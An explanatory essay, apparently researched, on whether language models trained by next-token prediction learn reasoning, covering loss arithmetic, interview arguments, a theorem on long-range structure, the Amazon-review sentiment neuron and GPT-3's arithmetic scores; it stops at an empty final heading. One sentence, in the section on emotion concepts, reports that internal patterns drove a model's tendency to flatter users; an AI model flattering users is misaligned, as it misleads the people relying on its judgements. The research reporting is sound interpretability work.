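# Can a model trained to predict the next word of internet text learn to reason and do arithmetic?

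## What next-word prediction trains, and why it might or might not teach reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. This procedure doesn't check whether statements are true, sums are correct or arguments are valid, so a wrong sum trains the network in the same way as a right one. Yet these models often answer sums and short logic problems correctly. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability comes from prediction alone, how far it extends beyond the training text, and what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

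### Tokens, pretraining and prompts

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a single byte, and the model predicts one token at a time. People often call this "next-word prediction", but the exact term is "next-token prediction".

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which prediction is the only objective. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn a base model into an assistant or a specialised problem-solver, such as training it on human preferences. Nearly all public chatbots have had a good deal of post-training, so everyday experience with them is a poor guide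 to what pretraining does by itself.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user supplies a text, the model gives probabilities for the next token, and a program picks one, appends it and feeds the longer text back in. A few-shot prompt starts with a few solved examples of the task, while a zero-shot prompt has none. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*), the early OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared what the weights hold to a person's hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the contents of the prompt to working memory. He said a model that gives a roughly correct account of a book from its weights will do much better with the full chapter in the prompt.

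### The loss, and what one sum is worth

During pretraining the developers minimise a single number, the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, and p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave token t after processing all the tokens before it. The loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, averaged over all tokens, and lower is better. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats.

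A model would reach zero loss only if it correctly predicted every token with certainty. This is impossible on real text because most sentences could continue in several ways. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, therefore split the loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second, the only part that training can reduce, is a divergence that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies.

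Arithmetic has little effect on this average if answers to sums are rare, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a text reads "48 plus 76 is 124", and 124 is one token. A model that gives this token a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6 nats on it, while a model that gives it 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. Getting the sum right therefore saves about 4.6 nats on that token. But if only one token in 100,000 is an answer of this kind, the average saving is 0.000046 nats per token. If one token in twenty is a comma, a model that gives each comma a probability 0.1 percent higher than before lowers its average loss by slightly more than a model that has learned to add.

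But training sets are very large. In the conversation with Karpathy, Patel put the training text of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, at 15 trillion tokens. If one token in 100,000 were the answer to a sum, a text of that length would contain 150 million worked sums. Arithmetic can therefore have a tiny weight in the loss even with a huge number of examples, and much of the disagreement is about which of these two facts matters more.

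### What would count as reasoning

"Reasoning" has many meanings, so this section defines it by a test. A model reasons in a general way about a kind of problem if it correctly answers instances it has not seen, in different surface forms, and over several steps. For addition, this means adding pairs of numbers that were not in the training text; solving the same sum written as "48 + 76", as "forty-eight and seventy-six", and as a story about two baskets of apples; and solving problems in which the result of one sum is used in the next. A model can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. The test does not require the model to be conscious of the steps or to add the way people do.

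Reasoning differs from memorisation, in which a model produces an answer because the same problem and answer appeared in its training text. Memorisation is hard to rule out because few outsiders can search a large model's training text, and test problems leak into it, which researchers call contamination. Transfer is success on a task the model was not directly trained on, thanks to what it learned from another task.

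Three questions tend to run together here, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others:

- Does pretraining create the ability, or does it come from something later?
- Does the ability generalise, or does it cover only problems close to the training text?
- Does the model use the ability when someone asks it to?

A chatbot that solves olympiad problems has gone through both pretraining and post-training, so its success alone doesn't show which stage created the ability. A base model that adds reliably might still continue "48 plus 76 is" with a joke if the prompt looks like the opening of one. The model has the ability, but the prompt didn't bring it out. Elicitation means bringing out an ability a model already has, through a better prompt, many samples or a little further training. Even a model that adds every time someone asks can fail when the numbers get longer.

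### The argument that prediction leads to reasoning

The case for an answer of yes has four premises.

1. Text contains the results of reasoning: sums with their answers, proofs with their conclusions, detective stories that name the culprit at the end.
2. To predict such passages with very low loss, a model has to compute those results.
3. Training finds networks that carry out the computations.
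4. A prompt can call on the computations when a user needs them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made a well-known argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023) that next-token prediction could let a model surpass human performance. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had suggested that it might only match it. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He granted that this is statistics, but said that compressing those statistics requires working out what in the world produces them. People write what they write because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he argued that a good enough predictor could deduce these from the text. If asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, he said, such a model could extrapolate to that person's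 behavior even if no such person exists.

Some arithmetic supports the compression argument. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers. A table of their sums would not fit into a model with 70 billion weights, while the column method from primary school takes only a few lines to write down. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has room for only about 0.07 bits per token of its training text, far too little to store the text word for word. Where a short procedure generates many of the tokens, the procedure takes less space to store than the tokens do. It is less clear what a network learns where a procedure generates only a few tokens. No text contains all 810 billion sums, and a network could store the common ones and guess the rest.

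Sutskever's version depends heavily on the word "well", because he was describing what a predictor would have to be like if its predictions were good enough. His argument doesn't settle how good they must be or whether any actual model has reached that level, which are empirical questions. He later said in a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

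### Form, meaning and shortcuts

Linguists have pressed one objection to the first two premises harder than anyone else. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning. Training text contains only the forms, such as the word "apple". They argue that a model trained on forms alone therefore has no access to meaning, and that readers supply the coherence they find in its output because they cannot help interpreting fluent text as the work of someone who intends something by it. On their account, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often they go together. They called it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means random in the sense of probability theory.

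That phrase combines a claim about meaning, that the model's words refer to nothing, with a claim about mechanism, that the model recombines sequences it has seen. The claim about meaning matters little for arithmetic, because the column method treats digits as marks on paper. Someone who follows its rules, such as writing 4 and carrying 1 when adding 8 and 6, will get the right answer whether or not the digits stand for anything. So even if the training text is only form, it may contain all that a network needs to learn to add. The claim about mechanism matters more, and experiments can test it, because a system that only recombines stored sequences should fail on sums it has never seen. GPT-3's results on sums were an early test of this kind.

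The mechanism claim gets support from how easily a model can lower its loss through shortcuts, without learning to add. In the earlier example, the correct answer to "48 plus 76 is" started with a probability of 0.01. A model that has learned only that such answers often have three digits and begin with 1 would give about that probability to each of the hundred numbers from 100 to 199. If it also learns that the answer ends in 4 when the numbers being added end in 8 and 6, ten candidates remain, each with a probability of 0.1, and the loss on the correct answer falls by half, from 4.6 nats to 2.3. The model now has a much lower loss on sums, but it has not learned to carry a digit and is wrong nine times out of ten.

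Bender, Gebru and colleagues use similar evidence from language tests to conclude that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems like BERT, a 2018 Google model. BERT had set record scores on several tests of language understanding, but other researchers carefully altered the test items and showed that such systems were exploiting accidental cues in them. The conclusion goes further than this evidence. The altered tests show that particular models took shortcuts on particular tests, which is a good reason to distrust scores, but they don't show what a larger model would do on a test where the shortcuts no longer work.

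The same paper holds that the text a language model generates is not grounded in "any model of the world", but later work on a small network called Othello-GPT is evidence against this. Researchers trained the network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network had learned to track the board even though it had seen only form, a sequence of move names. However, a board of 64 squares is a much smaller world than the one internet text describes, and Othello-GPT had nothing else to learn.

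### Rare computations and impossible ones

In the Patel interview, Karpathy defended the premise that training finds the computations. He said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives the model a great deal of knowledge, and by exposing the model to the algorithmic patterns in internet text, it builds small circuits that can do things like learn from the examples in a prompt. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", the practical way to reach a starting point from which further learning can work. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls a cognitive core, because he suspects that the knowledge holds models back on tasks the internet doesn't cover.

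In one experiment, researchers trained a network on sequences of paired numbers, x and y, with each sequence drawn from a differentline. Given a few pairs and a new x, the network supplied the right y, which amounts to fitting a line to the examples, or linear regression. When the researchers examined the weights, they found a resemblance to gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used to train neural networks. So prediction training can produce a working procedure, and this one handled new lines. But the training sequences contained only this task. One objection is that in ordinary text, a computation like addition competes with everything else that would lower the average prediction error, and most of that is far more common. With limited weights and training, a network might improve on commas, names and turns of phrase for a very long time before a method for carrying digits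 would reduce the error enough to justify the weights it needs.

The usual reply is that a model eventually has little left to learn from common patterns. Once it predicts commas about as well as anyone could, the remaining loss on commas is entropy, which further training cannot reduce. But the answer to a sum in a carefully written text has almost no entropy, because anyone who can add can predict it. As the model improves, such tokens make up a larger share of the avoidable loss. This makes it plausible that reasoning would come late and in large models, though how late remains unclear. The argument also does not settle whether the model will learn a method or a shortcut, because both reduce the avoidable loss, and the shortcut may come first and use less of the model's capacity.

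Even unlimited examples would not help a model learn some computations. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can write endless true sentences of this form without factoring anything, by multiplying some primes and printing the product before the primes. A model that predicts from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for factoring the product of two large random primes. Predicting a text can therefore be much harder than writing it. This supports Sutskever's view that good prediction would take more than copying the writer, but it also means that, if the computer scientists are right, low loss on some ordinary-looking text is out of reach.

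### Imitation and goals

Even if a model has learned these computations, a prompt may not trigger them. Richard Sutton, who developed many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards, criticized language models in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*). He said that they mimic people, whereas intelligence is about figuring out what to do. In his view, mimicking people, who have a model of the world, is not the same as having one. He holds that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that it does not change when something unexpected happens.

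In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so there is a fact about what is right that the system can check its beliefs against. Sutton argues that pretraining has no such fact, because "there's no right thing to say", only what somebody did say. Patel answered that the models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton would not count that as a goal, because the model's predictions change nothing in the world, including which tokens come next.

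Patel published a longer reply in October 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. In each one-token episode, the model guesses the next token and gets a reward that depends on the probability it gave to the actual one. He grants that the reward reflects what a human was likely to write, not ground truth about the world. But he thinks imitation obviously helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards, which is what matters to him. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thinks they could not have done so from scratch, because a model with no knowledge of human text would never get enough answers right to learn from.

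Sutton had heard the suggestion in the interview and was not persuaded. He said that starting from human knowledge isn't bad in principle, but that in practice researchers become locked into it, and methods that learn from experience overtake theirs. Patel's own example fits either view. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none. Both played better than any human, and AlphaZero was the stronger of the two.

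Much of the disagreement between Sutton and Patel is about the best route to general intelligence, and their views on arithmetic are closer than they sound. Sutton told Patel that mathematical problems are different because working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions resembles ordinary planning, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. The empirical world, in his view, has to be learned by acting in it. Patel defends imitation as preparation for reinforcement learning. If the results become impressive only after that further training, it remains an open question how much a base model can do.

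Sutton's point about the absence of a right answer does apply to the base model. If a prompt contains three sums with wrong answers and then a fourth sum, a good predictor should expect a fourth wrong answer, because that is the most likely continuation. The model might contain a flawless method for adding and still print a wrong answer. Few-shot prompts work for the same reason, with three correct examples making a correct fourth likely. So to ask a base model a question, one writes the beginning of a document in which the right answer would come next. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models are bad at reasoning over several steps when they don't write the steps out and quite good when they do, which is another case where the answer depends on the text around it.

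### What the theorem on long-range structure proves

Most of this debate rests on intuition, but Cao and Vempala prove a result about what low loss on one token at a time implies about many tokens in a row. Their result bears on whether a model with low loss could rely on shallow statistics alone.

Their main tool is the distinguisher, a program that takes the beginning of a document and the k tokens that follow, and returns 0 or 1. It might return 1 whenever those k tokens contain a false sum. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all positions in the real text. If no distinguisher up to a given size has an advantage above ε, then no check of that size can reliably tell the model's output from the training text. Simple statistical models fail this test badly. A model that uses only the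 last two words can predict the next one very well, but any grammar checker that uses a few more words will be able to tell its output from real text.

The theorem states that minimising next-token loss is enough to defeat all such distinguishers at once. One picks a network size at random from a suitable range, finds the lowest-loss network of that size and of the next size up, and keeps the smaller network if the larger one is hardly better. With probability at least 0.9, the kept network is indistinguishable from the training text, up to ε, for every distinguisher of size up to ℓ that runs within a set time. The required network size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ and does not depend on document length.

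If some distinguisher has an advantage of α against the model, the model can be improved by multiplying the probability of each continuation on which the distinguisher returns 1 by e^(−α), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k and that a slightly larger network can carry it out. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by ε²/4k, no distinguisher of the permitted size has an advantage above ε, and showing this does not require knowing what the distinguishers are. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so it can drop by that much only a limited number of times as the network grows. If a network size is picked at random from a range ten times as long as that limit, the next increase in size will probably not produce such a drop.

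This supports the argument about reasoning. Cao and Vempala give the example of training text made up of multi-step arithmetic, algebra or logical deductions that a small network can check for correctness. A model that produced plausible nonsense there would fail the check, so at least in this setting, a model cannot minimize its loss with shallow statistics alone.

The setting is idealised, though. The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one step at a time with a fixed working memory, while today's large language models are mostly transformers. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss of all networks of that size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. It also measures loss on the true distribution of texts, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents a learner would need in practice. The network may be of moderate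 size, but the bound on the number of steps it takes per token is exponential in the window k. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is of the order of 2 to the power of 100 million, up to a constant in the exponent. The factoring example suggests that very long running times are unavoidable for certain texts. Proposed factors can be checked quickly by multiplying them, so the theorem guarantees a network that passes this check. That is consistent with the difficulty of factoring only if the network may take extremely long to run.

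Rarity is a problem here too. The advantage is an average over all positions in the text, so the guarantee is much weaker for rare content than for common content. Suppose a model matches the training text perfectly except that it gets every sum wrong, and one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. At most one 100-token window in a thousand contains such an answer, so the advantage of a checker of sums is at most 0.001. This model therefore satisfies the theorem when ε is 0.01. Ruling it out requires an ε below 0.001, more than ten times smaller, which increases the bound on the network's size by a factor of more than ten thousand.

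Lastly, the theorem guarantees only that the network's output resembles the training text. In the example of the derivations, the output is correct because the training text is assumed to be correct. If five percent of the sums in a text are wrong, the network that the theorem describes gets about five percent of its sums wrong, in the places where people do. A distinguisher could pick out a network that got them all right. The resemblance also holds given the beginning of each document, which reduces this problem a little. After a page from a careful textbook, the real continuation is nearly always right, so a continuation that resembles it will be too. But the guarantee only covers beginnings drawn from the training text, and a user's question may look like nothing in it.

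## Sentiment analysis learned from predicting Amazon reviews

Sentiment analysis means deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. The standard method is to train a classifier on thousands of texts that people have labelled. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever instead trained a network only to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). They found a single unit in the network whose value followed the sentiment of the text. Sutskever had this result six years before he made his argument about prediction to Patel. Judging the tone of a review is much easier than reasoning over several steps, but the network learned to track sentiment from prediction alone.

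### The network and its training text

The training text was 82 million reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes. A byte is one character in plain English text, so the network had to learn spelling too. The researchers were not sure that such a low-level objective would produce anything as abstract as sentiment.

The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that updates a list of numbers, called the cell state, after each byte. Learned gates set how much of each number to keep and how much new information to add. In the multiplicative version used here, the incoming byte also changes how the old state feeds into the new one, so each possible byte has its own rule for updating the memory. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units, each holding one number of the cell state. One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors. The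 final loss was 1.12 bits per byte (0.78 nats), about the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely characters.

### Fitting a classifier to the network's state

To find out what the state contained, the researchers ran a labelled text through the network and recorded the 4,096 numbers at the end, squashed to lie between −1 and 1. They then fitted a logistic regression:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁h₁ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆))

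Here h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ are the recorded numbers. The labelled examples determine only b and the weights w, and the network itself does not change. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, which helps when only a few units matter.

This classifier only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's state. It never receives the words, so it can't determine from them that "not bad" is mild praise. If it classifies reviews accurately, the network's state must already contain the sentiment in a form that a weighted sum can recover. The labels are still necessary because nothing in the network marks which combination of units means "positive".

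On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier got 91.8 percent right in the two-way version of the task, compared with the previous best of 90.2 percent from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 11 labelled sentences were enough to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the 30 models. On the finer-grained version of the task, the classifier scored 52.9 percent, slightly below the record of 53.6.

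The classifier used surprisingly few units, and the researchers found from its weights that one unit mattered far more than the rest. A threshold on this unit's value correctly classified 92.30 percent of full-length film reviews from IMDB, against 92.88 percent using all 4,096 units. The value changes as the model processes the text, with large jumps at words like "best" and "horrendous". In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

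### Why predicting bytes rewards tracking sentiment

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network represented sentiment so cleanly. They tentatively suggested that it did so because sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review. A customer whose zip broke on the second day is more likely to write "disappointed" and "refund" than "love" and "recommend". Because the network predicts one byte at a time, sentiment helps mostly with the first letter or two of such a word, after which the rest of the spelling is nearly certain.

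Sentiment helps a network predict words several times in nearly every review, so learning it reduces the average loss more than learning to add does. To take invented numbers, suppose a review contains five places where the writer picks either a favourable or an unfavourable word. A network that ignores sentiment gives each kind a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats at each place. If a network that tracks sentiment gives 0.9 to the kind that fits and is right nine times in ten, its average loss is 0.33 nats. This reduces the loss by about 1.8 nats over the review, or 0.004 nats per byte, since the average review in the training text is about 460 bytes long. In the earlier example, learning to add reduced the loss by only about a hundredth as much per token, because sums are rare.

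This explains why the network would track sentiment, but not why a single unit would represent so much of it. The researchers suggested that the LSTM's update rule might contribute, because its gates act on each unit separately. Earlier work had found LSTM units that tracked the position within a line or whether the text was inside a quotation, and the researchers considered the sentiment unit a scaled-up case of the same thing.

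### Overwriting the unit

A classifier could recover sentiment from the network even if the network didn't use it, so the researchers had the network write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. At +1 it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote lines such as "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes included a favourable sentence, perhaps because the training text had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

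Adelani, Mai and colleagues measured the effect with their own version of the network in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019). They gave the network 1,000 real reviews as openings, generated 20 new reviews from each, and used a separate classifier to check whether the sentiment stayed the same. On Amazon reviews, the sentiment stayed the same in 63.2 percent of cases when they left the unit alone and in 70.7 percent when they fixed it at the right value. On reviews from Yelp, a site for local businesses, fixing the unit made no real difference (71.0 percent without, 70.1 percent with). The opening review already conveys the sentiment, so fixing the unit can add less, but the effect is still much weaker than the samples suggest.

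### What the unit leaves out

The network stored information about sentiment redundantly across many units. Radford and colleagues had inferred that one unit held almost all of it, since that unit did nearly as well alone as all 4,096 did together. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed that unit and fitted a new classifier to the rest. It scored 91.87 percent on the Stanford sentences, compared with 91.76 percent using every unit and 88.52 percent using the sentiment unit alone. Most random sets of 100 units also beat the sentiment unit. These results undermine the claim about a single unit, but not the claim that the network learned about sentiment from prediction. A network that Donnelly and Roegiest trained also developed a strongly predictive unit, with the signs reversed, so the original was not a fluke of one training run.

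In a more damaging test, Donnelly and Roegiest added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52 percent, close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72 percent. A classifier that used the state averaged over the whole sentence stayed at about 89 percent in both cases. The final state therefore depends too much on whatever came last, at least in short texts. On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy held up when one word was added but fell when ten were.

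Radford and colleagues had reported that accuracy on Yelp reviews levelled off after about ten labelled examples, then rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22 percent, slightly below the 95.64 percent of a linear classifier that used only the 500,000 most common sequences of up to five words. They pointed out that product reviews contain little about hospitality or atmosphere. The linear classifier's score also shows that shallow cues are enough for high accuracy on this task, so a high score on reviews is poor evidence of reasoning.

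The network did badly at judging how closely two sentences are related in meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 for a network built for such tasks. The test used sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", which are unlike those in product reviews. The researchers had chosen training text that resembled their main test because they thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

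### GPT-1 and the word "very"

A year later OpenAI trained GPT-1, its first transformer language model, on that kind of text: over 7,000 unpublished books, including adventure, fantasy and romance. GPT-1 also classified sentiment itself, which the LSTM in the 2017 experiment had not done. Given a review, the LSTM would have written more of it, and a separate program that people had fitted with labels classified the review as positive or negative. For a model to do this itself, the review's sentiment has to affect the probabilities of words that name that sentiment, such as "positive".

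In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested whether GPT-1, which had been trained to predict the text of novels, could classify sentiment without further training. They added "very" to the end of a sentence from the Stanford set and took as the model's answer whichever of "positive" and "negative" it rated more probable as the next word. OpenAI put the accuracy at about 80 percent. The same transformer trained only on labelled examples, without pretraining, reached 84.0 percent, so predicting novels alone had brought GPT-1 within about 4 percentage points of a network that had learned the task from labels. After fine-tuning, which is further training on the labelled examples, GPT-1 reached 91.3 percent.

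The researchers also tried zero-shot methods on other tasks, including answering multiple-choice questions, and performance rose steadily during pretraining. OpenAI added that networks with random weights did no better than chance. This supports the researchers' hypothesis that a model learns to perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. But people supplied part of the solution by choosing the word "very" and excluding all but two answers. "Positive" is hardly the natural next word after a film review and "very", and the test doesn't show that the model would have produced it without that restriction. The gap between 80 and 91 percent also doesn't show how much fine-tuning taught the model and how much it drew out abilities the model already had. GPT-3 later made few-shot prompts a common way to specify a task.

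### Sentiment in later language models

In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. A direction is a weighted sum of them, and a single unit is the special case where only one number has any weight. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of openly available base models. Both were trained on broad collections of text, so the representation does not depend on training only on reviews. In GPT-2, 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives were enough to find it.

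The direction responds to more than individual words. In 27 examples with negated words, such as "don't doubt", the value at the negated word usually changed sign between the first and the tenth layer. To test whether the model relies on the direction, Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia film reviews followed by "Review Sentiment:" and kept only those that contained a comma and that it classified correctly. Removing the direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing random directions lowered it by less than one percentage point. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model had stored the tone of a phrase at the punctuation after it, much as the 2017 unit shifted at the end of a sentence. Accuracy started at 100 percent only because of how the reviews were selected,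 but the contrast with random directions is strong evidence that the model uses the sentiment direction.

Language models can also learn sentiment from an objective other than left-to-right prediction. Diffusion language models learn to restore corrupted text, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that linear classifiers recover sentiment from them with a peak accuracy of 83 to 85 percent in models with 124 million weights and about 98 percent in models with 7 or 8 billion.

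*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia models through pretraining on four families of tasks, none of them specifically about sentiment. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, a linear classifier could already recover the answer almost perfectly from every model's internal state, but the largest model's own output was close to chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that model's output went from 0.52 to 0.91 over training and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. The classifier may have succeeded so early by picking up superficial features of the prompt, so this is weak evidence that the model had the ability from the start. It is better evidence that an answer can be recoverable from a model's state long before the model reliably gives it.

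Recent work has moved from positive and negative sentiment to particular emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then extracted a pattern of the model's internal activity for each emotion. These patterns influenced the model's behaviour, including its tendency to flatter users.

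Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested whether emotion directions also drive judgements of sentiment in two small Qwen2.5 chat models. A classifier using eight such directions could tell positive from negative tweets with 89 and 91 percent accuracy. Removing the directions at one layer lowered the models' accuracy on tweets by 9 to 10 percentage points, but it also disturbed their internal state more than removing random directions did. When the disturbances were equal in size, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than removing random ones in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews, the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues, because their intervention was much stronger. They acted on every layer and used a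 direction selected for its effect on the output.

Khan and colleagues also gave the models 20,000 Amazon reviews with a plain instruction to classify the sentiment. The smaller model, with half a billion weights, was right about 92 percent of the time, without a classifier trained on its internal state. But its developers had also trained it to follow instructions, so its accuracy can't be attributed to next-word prediction alone.

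## GPT-3's arithmetic

A model can classify most reviews correctly from a few telling words, but the one right answer to a sum can depend on every digit. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. GPT-3 is a transformer with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It was a base model, so it learned whatever arithmetic it could do by predicting text.

### Ten kinds of problem

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem. Eight were additions and subtractions of whole numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits. The other two were multiplications of numbers below 100 and problems with three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4\*8). For each kind, they generated 2,000 random problems and phrased them as questions, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" The few-shot prompts contained 50 solved problems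 of the same kind, and the one-shot prompts contained one. An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly right.

With 50 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got 100 percent of two-digit additions and 98.9 percent of two-digit subtractions right. On three-digit problems, it scored about 80 percent in addition and 94.2 percent in subtraction. Its accuracy in both operations fell to 25–26 percent with four digits and 9–10 percent with five. It got 29.2 percent of two-digit multiplications right. The table compares some of these scores (in percent) with those for shorter prompts and for a version with 13 billion weights, the second largest that OpenAI trained.

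| Problem | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | 13-billion version, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 55.5 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 8.4 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | under 10 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.1 |
| Three one-digit numbers | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 | under 10 |

Adding one solved problem to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9 to 99.6 percent. One example is too little to teach addition, so GPT-3 must have had the ability already, and the example mostly brought it out. On three-digit addition, accuracy kept rising as the number of examples went from one to fifty, which makes it harder to tell whether the examples brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. More examples could also lower accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter version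 scored 73.0 percent on two-digit addition with one example but only 55.5 percent with fifty. Brown and colleagues wrote that this version could solve such problems only half the time, which understates what it could do with a better prompt.

The scores in the last row are surprisingly low. Each step of 6+(4\*8) is easier than a typical two-digit addition, but GPT-3 solved only about a fifth of these problems. It had to give the final answer at once, without writing down that 4\*8 is 32. Brown and colleagues took the result as a sign of some robustness beyond single operations. That seems generous, because using the result of one operation in the next is basic to multi-step reasoning, and GPT-3 usually failed at it.

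### Checking for memorised sums

There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and GPT-3's training text could easily have contained most of their sums. A perfect score on two-digit addition could therefore come from memorization. Memorization is less plausible for numbers below 1,000, which form a million pairs. The researchers searched the training text for their three-digit test problems, written with a symbol ("556 + 497 =") or a word ("556 plus 497"), and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions.

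GPT-3 answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly. If it had memorised all of those answers, the search must have missed more than 90 problems in the training data for every one it found. For subtraction, the search must have missed more than 900 for every one it found. GPT-3 also did better at subtraction than addition, although the search found fewer subtractions. If it had memorised the answers, it would probably have done better at addition.

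However, an exact search can miss many sums. It won't find "497 plus 556" when the problem is "556 plus 497", or sums in columns, in spreadsheets, or on an invoice that lists items of 412 and 305 dollars and a total of 717. These may well outnumber the sums written with a plus sign. But they are unlikely to cover most of a random sample from a million pairs, so memorised answers probably account for only a small part of the three-digit scores.

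GPT-3 often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which Brown and colleagues took as further evidence that it was attempting the computation rather than recalling a table. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that a model would also miss carries if it had memorised the sums of single digits and applied them column by column. Such a model would need to store only a hundred facts, and it would have learned a pattern that looks like addition but lacks carrying, the hardest part. Carrying is especially difficult for a model that writes its answer from left to right. In 58 plus 47, the answer begins with 1 only because 8 plus 7 carries, so the model has to take the last digits into account before it writes the first one.

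Suppose a model adds each column separately, writes out the leftmost sum in full and never carries. It gets a two-digit addition right only when the last digits add up to 9 or less, which is true of 55 percent of random problems. Each further column multiplies its accuracy by 0.55, so it scores about 30 percent on three digits, 17 percent on four and 9 percent on five. GPT-3 scored 100 percent on two digits and 80 percent on three, so it must have gotten most carries right. Its 25.5 percent on four digits is only modestly better than the method without carrying, and its score on five digits is about the same. Brown and colleagues thought the scores on four and five digits suggested "at least some capacity to generalize to larger numbers of digits". The five-digit additions support this only if GPT-3 solved some problems that require a carry, and the overall score doesn't show whether it did.

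### Common and rare numbers

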